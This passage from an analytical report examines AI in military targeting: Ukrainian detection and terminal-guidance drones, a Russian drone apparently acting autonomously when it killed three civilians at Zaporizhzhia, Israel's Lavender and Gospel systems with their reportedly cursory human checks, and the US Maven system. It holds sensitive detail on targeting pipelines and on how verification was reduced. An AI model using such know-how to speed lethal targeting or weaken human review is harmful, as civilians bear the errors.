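| Searches many feeds and alerts an operator | The operator and the crew filming | Yes, at several later steps |
| Steers towards a selected target while the link holds | The pilot, often also a reconnaissance crew | Yes, if the pilot notices in time and takes over |
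| Steers towards a selected target after the link fails | At most a reconnaissance crew | No, unless the link returns |
| Searches an area and selects a target itself | Possibly nobody | Not if the drone has no radio link |

The search across many feeds is the closest Ukrainian equivalent to a machine-made target list. An alert flashes beside a feed that the operator may not have been watching. According to Andreasen, Avengers takes about 2.2 seconds to detect an item, but he doesn't say how long the operator then spends on the alert. Unlike an entry on a stored list, the alert comes with live video, so anyone who doubts it can look again or ask the crew to fly closer.

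### Terminal guidance

Terminal guidance exists mainly because of jamming. A pilot marks a target on the video, and the software stores its appearance, tracks it from frame to frame and corrects the drone's course. If Russian jamming then cuts the video or the controls, the drone continues without the pilot.

In *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a review for the American research organisation the Institute for the Study of War, Stepanenko (2025) found that neither side was using AI drones at scale in early June 2025. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years called the technology "raw". The drones had trouble following moving targets, and the cameras on FPV drones could not recognise a target 500 metres away. At 60 to 90 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 500 metres in 20 to 30 seconds, so a pilot could hand over to the software only in about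 the last half minute of flight.

Terminal guidance has since become much more common. By January 2026 Ukrainian units were increasingly using drones that could finish an attack on their own, according to Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting. In August Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in Ukraine's 413th drone regiment, told Business Insider that many of the country's drones had a target lock. Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*, which relays the interview, cites the Hornet, a midrange drone that communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal. A steep dive can turn the antenna away from the satellite, so the pilot may lose the picture just as the drone closes in.

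It is less clear how much the software has improved. Andreasen wrote in 2026 that experienced Ukrainian pilots often fly the last part by hand because they hit more targets that way. They can correct the aim point, follow a partly hidden target and notice when the software has locked onto the wrong feature. They use the automatic lock when the link begins to fail, which is when they are least able to check what the software is doing.

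Nobody can call back a drone that has no link to its operator, and unlike a shell in flight, which can't be called back either, it may switch to another object. Stepanenko describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet-3, a Russian attack drone, locked onto an armoured vehicle but turned aside at the last minute and hit a pile of debris.

### Where automation bias can enter

An operator can accept a false detection from the software. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade, told CEPA that trees confuse the software and that it sometimes mistakes puddles with a metallic glint for vehicles, so operators have to double-check automatic locks. Mistaking a puddle for a vehicle is fairly harmless, because a person who looks properly will see the error. A civilian van labelled as a vehicle is harder to reject, because the label is correct. The operator may wrongly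 assume that the marked vehicle is military, and a second look at the same picture may not correct that mistake.

An operator can also stop searching where no box appears. If the software finds 70 percent of enemy targets, the operator has to find the rest, but a person watching thirty feeds will naturally turn to the one with an alert. The army then misses targets. Civilians are also at risk, because software that looks for military objects is not designed to mark the people beside them. An operator focused on a boxed truck may not notice a family by the roadside.

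The ministry argues that Avengers reduces errors caused by fatigue, which is plausible because people who watch video for hours overlook things. But watchers may also notice less themselves when they use the program. The ministry has not published figures for either effect, so it is unclear whether watchers and the program together are more accurate than watchers alone.

Trusting a friend-or-foe colour is a bigger step than trusting a box, because allegiance is often not visible. Both armies use Soviet-designed vehicles, and a man in a winter coat shows few markings to a camera overhead. The software has to infer his side from his appearance or perhaps his position. If the red frame appears before the watcher has formed an opinion, confirmation bias can lead the watcher to mistake a spade for a rifle. The orange frame for doubtful cases helps by leaving the question to the watcher, provided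 the software uses it often enough.

With a lock, automation bias can affect the pilot's actions only while the link lasts. A pilot may mark a target carelessly because the software will guide the drone over the last stretch, or fail to take over when the marker slides onto something else. Once the link is lost, the pilot cannot intervene, and a diversion like the Lancet's is a machine failure. The pilots who prefer to fly by hand show that experienced crews do not routinely defer to the software. New pilots, who fly less well by hand, have more reason to rely on it.

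Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, is more pessimistic. In UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, he calls the idea of a human in the loop "a nonsensical argument", because operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. Correctly agreeing with the machine pleases everyone, while correctly disagreeing with it changes nothing. His argument fits a command post where alerts arrive faster than anyone can study them. It fits Volkov's crews less well, because they have seen the software mistake puddles for vehicles and they lose a drone when they wrongly believe it. They suffer no such loss when they mistake a civilian for a soldier, and they may never find out that they did. None of these accounts includes how often crews accept a wrong box, so they can be used to identify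 where the bias occurs but not to measure it.

### The drones at Zaporizhzhia

Russia has gone further towards removing the operator. Stepanenko's review described a Russian drone that reportedly selected its own targets and could strike without human authorisation, and that was launched 30 to 50 times a day in test groups of two to six. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U, a drone of this kind, near Pokrovsk in October 2025.

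On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times reported in August that Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators believed an AI system had guided it. In their reconstruction, operators sent the drone to that petrol station, where it looked for an object it had learned to recognise, probably a propane tank. It never reached a tank because, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, it failed to get round a neighbouring building and blew up there.

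Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and that the one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found that the drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that can process video on board and cost a few hundred dollars. The data on the module they examined was not encrypted, so they could read the stored terrain images and the code. They said the code showed what kinds of target the drone had been trained to attack.

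The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but they don't show that it chose a target. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that it could have been following a programmed route. The module and the terrain images are also consistent with a drone that used its camera only to navigate. The main evidence for target selection is therefore the code, which Ukrainians interpreted.

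Journalists could check some of this. New York Times reporters saw two other drones that had not exploded, and photographed the modules. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the modules were its product, but this does not show what they were doing. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article. Meduza attributes the readable module to "the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia", but several drones hit the city, and it is not clear that this was the fatal one. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the New York Times that, if the findings are confirmed, these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. The drone probably had no operator in its last minutes, but it is less certain that it was selecting a target.

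Even on the Ukrainian account, a person rather than the software chose the petrol station before launch. Petrol stations are normally civilian objects. Because the drone had no link to an operator, nobody could see a student in the picture and turn it away. The value of that safeguard depends on the operator, since the Russian pilot watched a young civilian on his screen and struck anyway. The drone hit a building on the way, so the case is little evidence of how well it recognises targets, but it does show that people can die from a navigation error that a pilot might have corrected.

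### Ukraine's own tests and rules

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, told New Scientist that about two years earlier ten Ukrainian quadcopters had flown to an area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar and switched to a "Terminator mode", in which they attacked whatever they found. According to 24 Kanal's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, the drones had no communications link and sent back no video. Crews who later flew ordinary drones over the area reported a couple of dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

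Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the test as unconfirmed, and UNITED24 Media calls Kokhanovskyy's statements the only evidence for it. Artillery and piloted drones also operate in the area, so the bodies and wrecked truck that the crews found do not establish what killed the men. The lack of video matters more for a comparison with live observation because, if the test took place, nobody could have known whether one of those soldiers was trying to surrender.

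A better-documented case is Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, when Ukraine smuggled drones by lorry to sites near Russian air bases and, by its own count, hit 41 aircraft. Ukraine said some drones lost their signal, used AI to continue along the planned route, and detonated automatically when they detected their targets. But planners had chosen the air bases in advance, and a bomber on a runway is far easier to identify than a man in a field.

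Mykhailo Fedorov, by then the former defence minister, said in August 2026 that Ukrainian forces were also testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza notes that there were no reports of deaths from those attacks. So Ukraine is testing drones comparable to those at Zaporizhzhia, but there is no good evidence that it uses them routinely against people.

Ukrainian officials say a person decides whether to strike. Yurii Myronenko, the Defence Ministry's inspector general, told UNITED24 Media that AI detects a target and recommends an attack, "but the decision ultimately lies with the operator". Major Danylo Polozhukhno of the 21st drone regiment said his unit uses automatic lock and tracking but no drones that select and strike targets without an operator. Matviyuk likewise says that drones strike only on an operator's command, to protect civilians.

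UNITED24 Media reports that the ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stage, but also that Ukraine has no official policy on autonomous weapons. Read strictly, the requirement would also rule out ordinary terminal guidance after a drone loses its link to the pilot, since nobody can verify the target at that point. In practice, the ministry must be counting the pilot's earlier choice of target as the human decision.

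The ministry's August 2026 announcement goes beyond even that looser reading. It names two of the most common uses for models trained on the Avengers images. One is terminal guidance towards a target an operator has acquired. In the other, a drone enters a designated area, detects a target autonomously and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". That might mean sending coordinates to a person if it is a reconnaissance drone, or striking the target if it is an attack drone. The announcement doesn't mention an operator approving such a strike.

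Ukraine plans to merge Avengers Labs, the platform for training these models, with a similar one run by Brave1, and to focus mainly on recognising aerial targets such as Shahed attack drones, according to UA.News' *Ukraine is integrating AI platforms for identifying aerial targets during combat*. Mistaking a bird for a Shahed wastes an interceptor, but the same software trained to find infantry can kill a civilian by mistake. The published detection rate doesn't distinguish between the two tasks.

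## What Israeli insiders and the army say about target review in Gaza

Ukraine's Avengers program draws boxes around possible targets on live video, so an operator who doubts one can look again. The two Israeli programs at the centre of the dispute over Gaza work mainly from stored data. Habsora, Hebrew for "the Gospel", proposes buildings and other places to attack. Lavender scores how likely people are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller militant group. To check a recommendation from either program, an analyst has to go back to the calls, phone records or images behind it. Insiders and the army disagree about how often analysts did that.

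*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a 2024 commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, says outsiders can't fully judge the reported claims unless the army gives them access to its systems.

### What the two systems do

A Washington Post investigation from December 2024, reprinted in the NZ Herald, gives the fullest description of Gospel. The Post obtained documents and interviewed more than a dozen people who knew the systems, many of them anonymously. By their account, Gospel runs hundreds of predictive algorithms on intercepted communications, satellite footage and social media data, and produces coordinates for tunnels, rockets and other possible targets. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the target bank.

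One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas fighters used to conceal digging for a buried rocket. A former officer said such tools cut a week of work to 30 minutes. That figure covers only the search; somebody still had to check whether a given piece of fabric hid a rocket, and the officer didn't say how long that took.

+972 Magazine's earlier investigation, *‘A mass assassination factory’* (2023), drew on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community and reported that Gospel also recommended attacks on private houses where suspected militants lived. According to the Post, estimates from the other algorithms fed into Gospel, which analysts could then query. Gospel and Lavender therefore overlap more than the usual division between buildings and people suggests, since a house can become a target solely because of a person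 who lives there.

Lavender draws on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, according to six intelligence officers who spoke to Abraham. Its developers gave it data on known militants. It looks for the same characteristics in other residents and rates almost everyone from 1 to 100. Three people told the Post that a score could rise because someone was in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed address or phone number, or appeared in Hamas files. The full list of inputs is not public. GreatReporter's *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that people who have lost their homes also move repeatedly and borrow relatives' phones, so the war could raise a civilian's score.

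In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026), an interview with netzpolitik.org, legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and computer scientist Rainer Rehak identify the method as positive-unlabelled learning. In this kind of machine learning, developers have examples of the group they want to find but no confirmed examples of people outside it. The program learns to measure how closely a person resembles the known members. Woodcock and Rehak are outside researchers, but their description fits what the insiders told Abraham.

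The program's scores depend on whose data it learns from as examples of known members. A source who had worked with the data science team told Abraham that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers. A program trained on rescue workers' calls will give high scores to other people who make similar calls.

A person also has to decide how high a score makes someone a target. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked at a lower threshold. The program then started marking police officers and civil defence staff. B. said the number of people marked peaked at 37,000 but changed all the time, because it depended on "where you set the bar". The figure is therefore not a count of militants the software had discovered or of people attacked.

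The army rejects this account. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It also denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one.

The army's broader denial is hard to reconcile with what one of its officers said in public. In a lecture at Tel Aviv University in 2023, the head of the data science and AI centre of Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, described a program that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his unit ranked the results and set a threshold, people made the final decisions, and the program had helped to identify Hamas missile squad commanders in 2021. Abraham obtained footage and slides of the lecture.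 The officer did not name Lavender, so the army may be right that Lavender is something else, but it had evidently used a program that did what its statement denies.

### Fifty targets a year and a hundred a day

The army has also boasted about its output. Aviv Kochavi, who had recently retired as chief of staff, told the Israeli outlet Ynet in 2023 that the army had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the fighting of May 2021 "the machine produced 100 targets in one day". GreatReporter calculates that this would be a 72,900 percent increase if the daily rate lasted all year, and adds that Kochavi was comparing rates of target production, not strikes.

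Kochavi's comparison overstates the machine's advantage even in producing targets. +972 Magazine reports that Israel struck between 5,266 and 6,231 targets in Gaza during 51 days of war in 2014. At 50 a year, an army would need more than a century to collect that many. Kochavi must have been thinking of an unusually slow period or one demanding type of target, and he compared it with a wartime rate.

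Israel attacked about 1,500 targets during the 11 days of fighting in 2021, and an officer of Unit 8200 credited data science with 450 of them, according to the Post. In the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, the army attacked 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day. At the start it could draw on a large bank of targets rather than only on new machine output, but the Post's sources say the bank ran low and Gospel refilled it. The army said in a press release on 2 November 2023 that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets.

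The insiders and the army disagree little about the volume of targets. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024), a legal commentary that tries to reconcile the two accounts, observes that the army doesn't appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. The army disputes what the insiders say happened between the recommendation and the strike.

### From a score to a bombed house

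According to the insiders, the process for a suspected junior militant starts when his score passes the threshold. An officer checks that he is male, usually from the voice on his phone, since Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their armed wings. Somebody then copies his name into a program that tracks phones and other signals, such as the one the army called "Where's Daddy?". When the program detects that he has come home, it alerts a targeting officer, who marks the house for bombing.

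One of Abraham's sources said that he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative, without a senior officer's decision, because the number of attacks had fallen. "In retrospect, it seems like a serious decision I made," he said.

The last part of Abraham's report, which Green Social Thought reproduces, explains how the army estimated before the strike how many civilians would die. Software took the number of people who had lived in the house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had supposedly left. If half were thought to have left, a house where ten people had lived was counted as holding five. The real number could be far higher, because displaced families often crowd into the houses that are still standing. In earlier wars, intelligence staff had watched a house to see who was there, but the sources said the army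 now skipped this to save time.

A soldier told the Post about an even rougher calculation for some 50 buildings in northern Gaza. His unit counted the phones connecting to a nearby mast and compared that count with the number of people thought to live in the district. If the count was 25 percent of that number or less, the program showed a green light, and a commander could consider bombing. A building with 40 residents could therefore be marked green with ten people inside. The count also missed people whose phone batteries were dead and children without phones.

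This procedure differs most from live observation in the delay between alert and bombing. One source recalled learning that a target was home at 8 p.m. The air force bombed the house at 3 a.m., after the man had moved elsewhere with his family. Two other families with children were in the building. A reconnaissance drone watching the house might have shown him leaving, but according to Green Social Thought's copy of the report, officers sometimes decided it was enough that a target had been home "in the last few hours".

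The army checked some targets visually. The soldier who spoke to the Post said it obtained real-time photographs of people inside their homes, by a method he would not describe, and used facial recognition to compare them with pictures of Hamas members. The matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers worried that a match only established who the man was, and nobody had confirmed that he was still active in Hamas. Live observation can correct a wrong address, but it rarely reveals whether a man at home with his family belongs to an armed group. At the tree line in Ukraine, the soldier's position and movement were evidence that he was a fighter.

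The sources said that after strikes on junior targets, the army no longer tried to find out whom it had killed. The air force reported whether the building had blown up. Without that check on who had died, nobody could learn from the results how often the software had been wrong.

The IDF says that its procedures require an individual assessment of military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target, that it reviews targets before strikes, and that it does not make these assessments "categorically". It also "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. The claim of individual assessment conflicts directly with the accounts of two of Abraham's sources, who described a fixed allowance of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. The army does not explain in its statement what an individual assessment consists of or how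 long it takes. The term could therefore cover the output of a program that multiplies the number of residents by an evacuation rate, since this produces a separate figure for each house.

### What insiders say about the checks

The 20-second figure comes from B., who told Abraham that he spent about that long on each target and got through dozens a day. He was describing the check that the target was male, after which the man could be bombed, subject to the estimate of civilian deaths. The figure therefore excludes work on the house and its occupants, but it includes all the time B. spent establishing that the man was a militant.

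The figure of 20 seconds per strike is one man's estimate of his own routine. Other sources confirmed that the check existed, but not how long it took. Later accounts have made the evidence look broader. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, published the same month, describes "intelligence officers" who gave each strike 20 seconds. By 2026 the Turkish state broadcaster was calling it an average for the army, in TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*.

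According to B. and other sources, Lavender was only an aid at first. About two weeks into the war, they said, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. "At first, we did checks to ensure that the machine didn't get confused," B. said, but later they checked only the target's sex.

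A random sample of that size gives a fairly good estimate of an error rate, with a margin of between three and four percentage points either way for 300 people. But the result applies only to the threshold in use at the time, and B. says the threshold later fell. The staff tested for affiliation with Hamas, which runs ministries and a police force as well as an armed wing, so an affiliated person was not necessarily a fighter. The sample may also have missed what B. called the most common error, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, and listening for a male voice would not catch that error either.

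Gospel's users also describe hurried checks. A former intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that a person would go over each target before an attack but "need not spend a lot of time" on it. The army set up its Targets Administrative Division in 2019 to produce targets with AI. Someone who had worked there said that staff followed a checklist and had no time to examine a target in depth, and that superiors judged them by how many targets they produced.

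The Post reports a wider range of review times. In the first days of the war, about 300 soldiers worked round the clock in what insiders called the target factory. Many of the analysts had to vet recommendations from Gospel and Lavender, and vetting one could take from three minutes to five hours. The newspaper doesn't attribute these times to a particular person, so they are no better sourced than B.'s 20 seconds.

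The newspaper's reporting on the rules is firmer. Three people said that before the war, analysts had to confirm each entry in the target bank with at least two independent sources and keep it up to date. Five said a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate it. A prediction from Lavender had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence, presumably meaning evidence produced by people rather than algorithms. Two people said the army cut this to one at the start of the war.

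One of the Post's sources thought that reduction was acceptable in wartime, but said, "The problem was that then they sometimes cut all the work." The soldier who described the photographs said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza Division, the army's command for the area, had sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions at all.

The army's answer has changed little since 2023. It says its directives require analysts to examine targets independently and confirm that they meet the legal definitions. In a public explanation in June 2024, summarised by GreatReporter, it added that an authorised officer must approve each target and that its data tools "do not generate orders for strikes". It told the Post that the tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process".

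Most of the army's statement describes what its directives require. An insider who says his unit ignored a directive, or that a superior waived it, doesn't contradict the claim that the directive existed. The statement about accuracy concerns results, but the army published no figures with it. A tool may well find tunnels more accurately than a tired analyst but still identify fighters poorly.

### Whether the accounts contradict each other

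In a footnote, Kahn and colleagues call the account that reviews took only seconds "likely incorrect". Citing the Post's investigation, they argue that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement.

That investigation does show that reviews lasting seconds were not the general rule, since some analysts spent hours on a target. But one of its sources says that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male, which is the same check B. describes. Another describes strikes with no check at all. The footnote leaves out both accounts. The footnote's alternative explanation also fits Abraham's report quite well, because a commander who accepts 90 percent confidence and tells his staff to move on will produce reviews that last seconds.

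The table sets out the checks by time, type of target and source.

| Check before approval | When | Targets | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two independent sources, then an officer and a lawyer | Before the war | Entries in the target bank | Three to five people, Post |
| One piece of human-derived intelligence instead of two | From the outset of the war | People marked by Lavender | Two people, Post |
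| Vetting of three minutes to five hours | First days of the war | Recommendations from Gospel and Lavender | Post, no individual cited |
| Target's sex only, about 20 seconds | After about two weeks | Suspected junior militants | Several officers for the check, one for the time, Abraham |
| Target's sex only | "At certain times" | People marked by Lavender | One person, Post |
| None | Undated | People attacked by some Gaza Division troops | One soldier, Post |

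The target's rank explains much of the difference in review times. An intelligence source who defended the practice told Abraham that verification was worth an officer's time only if the target was a senior commander. For a junior militant, he said, "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it". The Post's range covers both systems and apparently all ranks, so reviewers in the same room could routinely have spent five hours on a commander or a tunnel and much less on a foot soldier on the same day. In any case, 300 people could not have spent five hours on each of 37,000 suspects within a few weeks.

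Target review may also have differed between units. The target factory was a specialised centre, while the soldiers in the Gaza Division were, according to a colleague, poorly trained in using the technology. Several of Abraham's sources had served in target operation rooms. Neither report shows how many strikes came from each place.

Both reports describe checks that became less thorough as the war went on, with some checking at first and sometimes none later, but Abraham's sources disagree about the dates. Some say the army gave blanket approval to Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. One says the army added everyone on the lists to the tracking programs a few weeks later, after ground troops had entered Gaza. Another, E., says the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. If E. is right, the bombing stopped at about the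 time the blanket approval began. He may have been counting from the approval, or may have seen only his own unit's work. The sources agreed that by April 2024 the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets for attacks on homes.

The two investigations are not fully independent, because both rely on unnamed people from the same small community, and some may have spoken to both outlets. But the Post also had documents and interviewed former commanders, and its sources had no obvious reason to repeat B.'s account of the male-only check if their own experience had been different.

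The evidence supports the claim that, in the first weeks of the war, some officers approved suspected junior militants marked by Lavender after checking only that they were men. For at least one officer, this check took about 20 seconds. This claim is narrower than the one that became famous. Nobody outside the army can calculate how many of the dead had gone through that check.

### Testimony from 2026

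The documentary *NAZA*, by Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor, opened in Venice in 2026 and draws on 24 anonymous whistleblowers from the army and intelligence services. According to *Israel army rejects testimonies in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza*, an AFP report in Prothom Alo, they describe Lavender picking people out by their calls, movements and contacts, and compare their work to a factory or a video game. The film adds witnesses, but Abraham also collected the earlier accounts, and some of his original six sources may be among the 24.

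The army "categorically rejects" the testimony. It objects that nobody can verify the speakers' identities or service, and that they make claims about strategy "clearly beyond the knowledge of junior-level soldiers". The second objection is fair when applied to statements about what the high command intended, but it has less force against an analyst's description of his own work. The army also said that only human personnel selected and approved strikes. B.'s account is consistent with the claim about approval, since he describes approving strikes himself.

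Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* relays a separate set of interviews that the newspaper Haaretz published in 2026. A veteran called A. said that the army had brought reservists with no intelligence background into the Targeting Directorate, where they searched for "the most insignificant targets". Anyone who displayed Hamas symbols or identified with Hamas on Facebook could be marked, and A. said that some of these people were fighters and others were only members.

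Here, people rather than software seem to have done the searching. If an untrained reservist could turn a Facebook post into a target, removing Lavender would not have restored careful review. Some of the blame placed on the software belongs to the decision to pursue every Hamas member, whatever his rank, with a staff that could never have examined so many people properly.

The same interviews describe the army's attempt on 31 October 2023 to kill Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander who was in a tunnel under the Jabalia refugee camp. Intelligence staff did not know which building he was beneath. They calculated that the attack would kill or wound about 100 people and referred the decision to the chief of staff. The army then brought down several occupied buildings. A. said the death toll was later put at around 250. Review by the chief of staff did not make up for the missing location or stop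 the army from accepting a large number of civilian deaths.

None of these accounts includes an official finding about review times. TRT Haber, relaying a later +972 investigation, says that by August 2026 the army had examined only about 150 of tens of thousands of attacks and had put no senior officer on trial. TRT's article is openly hostile to Israel and gives the number second-hand. The army's inquiries into single strikes, such as the one on an aid convoy that its drone operators had been watching on video, would not show how a target room handled its ordinary work. Establishing that would require the approval logs, with the times at which an officer opened and accepted each entry.

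### Automation bias and orders to accept

The clearest risk of automation bias is among commanders rather than analysts. A former senior official told the Post that reports to commanders did not reveal whether a finding came from an algorithm or from a human source. "Everything was treated as the same," the official said. An analyst could click through to the evidence, but a commander reading the report could not tell which findings were predictions. An internal audit had found one of the language programs less accurate than a human officer, so a commander who gave the program's findings the same weight as an officer's was relying on it more than its accuracy warranted, even if he distrusted computers.

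Training commanders to be sceptical of AI would do little here because they would not know when to be sceptical. Labelling each finding would be an easy remedy, but it could also lead some commanders to dismiss sound predictions.

The civilian estimates can easily lead to an error of omission. A green light means that few phones are active in the district. A commander who takes it to mean that few people are in the building overlooks children without phones and families with flat batteries, because the program gave no warning of them. The soldier who described the formula thought that the older practice of phoning residents would have been slower but more accurate.

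Officers who treated errors statistically are harder to classify. One told Abraham that officers went ahead without being sure the machine was right about a person, because "you know that statistically it's fine". B. said he trusted the statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may have been right, since grief and anger distort judgement. If soldiers in that state would have been wrong about one man in five, a program that is wrong about one in ten makes fewer mistakes per person marked. But it can still kill more civilians in total by marking many times as many people. A low average error rate also doesn't fulfil the duty to do everything feasible to verify each target, because an officer might have found out with a few more minutes' work that a particular man was a policeman.

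Sources said the army asked them to treat a marking by Lavender essentially as an order, with no requirement to find out why the machine had made it. An analyst may follow such an order without trusting the software. B. saw his own role clearly, describing himself as having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Kahn and colleagues attribute over-reliance on such systems to human error, except where standing procedures tell operators to follow the advice uncritically. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch likewise says in +972 Magazine that how an army uses these systems is a human decision.

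Bias may still have influenced the order. Whoever approved the lists ended the checks because those checks had given a good result on one sample, and then apparently kept the order in force when the threshold moved. That looks like trusting the program more than the test justified. They may also have knowingly traded accuracy for speed, as the officer who spoke of accepting "the margin of error" suggests. The testimony comes mostly from people who received the order, and they can't say what those who issued it believed.

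Of the reported cases, the Gaza Division soldiers are the best candidates for individual automation bias. They attacked without the one piece of human-derived intelligence that the rule still required. If they knew the rule and skipped the check because they trusted Lavender's output, that is strictly an error of commission. They may equally have been in a hurry, or never have learned the rule, given how little training they had. The West Point experiment that Kahn and colleagues report can separate such causes better because its cadets were free to overrule the advice. That freedom also means the experiment can't represent an officer under orders to accept the advice.

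## Records of the American Maven system, from Somalia to Iran

American forces do much of their target-finding in one program, the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. The Israeli army divided this work among several programs. Far fewer insiders have described the daily use of Maven than of the Israeli programs, so the evidence is mostly official totals, one reporter's interviews, and counts of civilian deaths from an earlier campaign in Somalia.

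### From drone video to a target file

Project Maven began in 2017 as a way to search drone video. Cameron Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, recalled in his *Written Statement for the Record* to a House subcommittee that analysts at that time could spend sixteen-hour days watching the feeds. Maven's engineers wanted software that would alert an analyst when something of interest appeared. Like Ukraine's Avengers, this early version marked objects on pictures that a person could look at again. According to Shabibi (2026) in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the British casualty monitor Airwars, Google worked on the project first but pulled out in 2018 after protests over its role, and Palantir took its place.

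Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven, calls the present system "Google Earth for war" in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026). It now combines satellite pictures, drone video and other data on one map. Image-recognition models from Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and other companies search for objects, and each white dot on the map is stored with its elevation, coordinates, a description of what is there and a friend-or-foe label. The software also helps people select targets and pairs each one with a suitable weapon. The system receives more than 179 data feeds, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), which summarises an interview with Manson.

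Language models, including Anthropic's Claude, came later. A person familiar with Claude's military use told The Independent that it helps staff get through large numbers of intelligence reports faster than a human could, and that humans still choose what to strike.

People make decisions at two or more points. A targeter, the soldier who works through the possible targets on the screen, accepts or rejects them, and a commander authorises the strike. Lawyers and intelligence staff may examine the file in between, but the public accounts of Maven don't show how often they do. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), The New Yorker reported that a person needed four clicks to get from identifying a target to destroying it. The software therefore requires few steps, but the number of clicks doesn't show how long an officer spends checking a target before each one.

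Maven's output has also contributed to strikes in Ukraine. Manson told Democracy Now! that after Russia's invasion in 2022, American staff used the improved software to find Russian equipment and sent the Ukrainians "points of interest". They avoided the word "target" because Washington did not want to become a direct participant in the war. In one case they reported a mobile missile launcher, and the Ukrainians hit it 18 minutes later. These messages still worked as target nominations, and they left verification to the Ukrainians. Manson doesn't say whether a Ukrainian drone crew looked at the launcher during those 18 minutes.

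### What the target counts measure

The United States announced that it had struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes this as a tenfold increase over the number of targets the military could process before Maven, and raises the question of how much scrutiny each target could have received.

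The question is reasonable, but readers can't answer it from the announcement, which gives the number of targets hit in a day, not the number examined. Missile bases and command posts stay in place, so staff may have worked on many of the files for months before the war, and the first day of a war can use up much of a target bank that took years to fill. If so, some reviews may have been long, and the greater danger would be outdated information, which reporters have linked to the strike on a girls' school in Minab.

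Later totals are a better guide to ongoing targeting, because the list prepared in advance runs down. CSIS put the rate at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. The Trump administration's total on day 32 was 11,000, an average of about 340 a day, which is within that range. In mid-May, Stanley gave a total of "upwards of 13,000", only about 2,000 more than six weeks earlier, so the bombing must have slowed sharply or stopped well before he testified. He credited Maven and a second data platform with enabling all of these strikes. Manson is more careful, saying that the first day's total was not exclusively due to AI.

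In June the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said in a sworn court declaration, quoted by Just Security, that Grok, a language model from Elon Musk's xAI, had contributed to work in Maven that sent "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours" during the campaign. The officer made the declaration in a lawsuit against xAI, where the government may have had reason to stress how useful Grok was. The two numbers are nearly equal, so most targets received a single weapon. A "target" in these totals may often be one building or one launcher on a larger site. A base with thirty such targets could need thirty files but only one decision about whose base it was.

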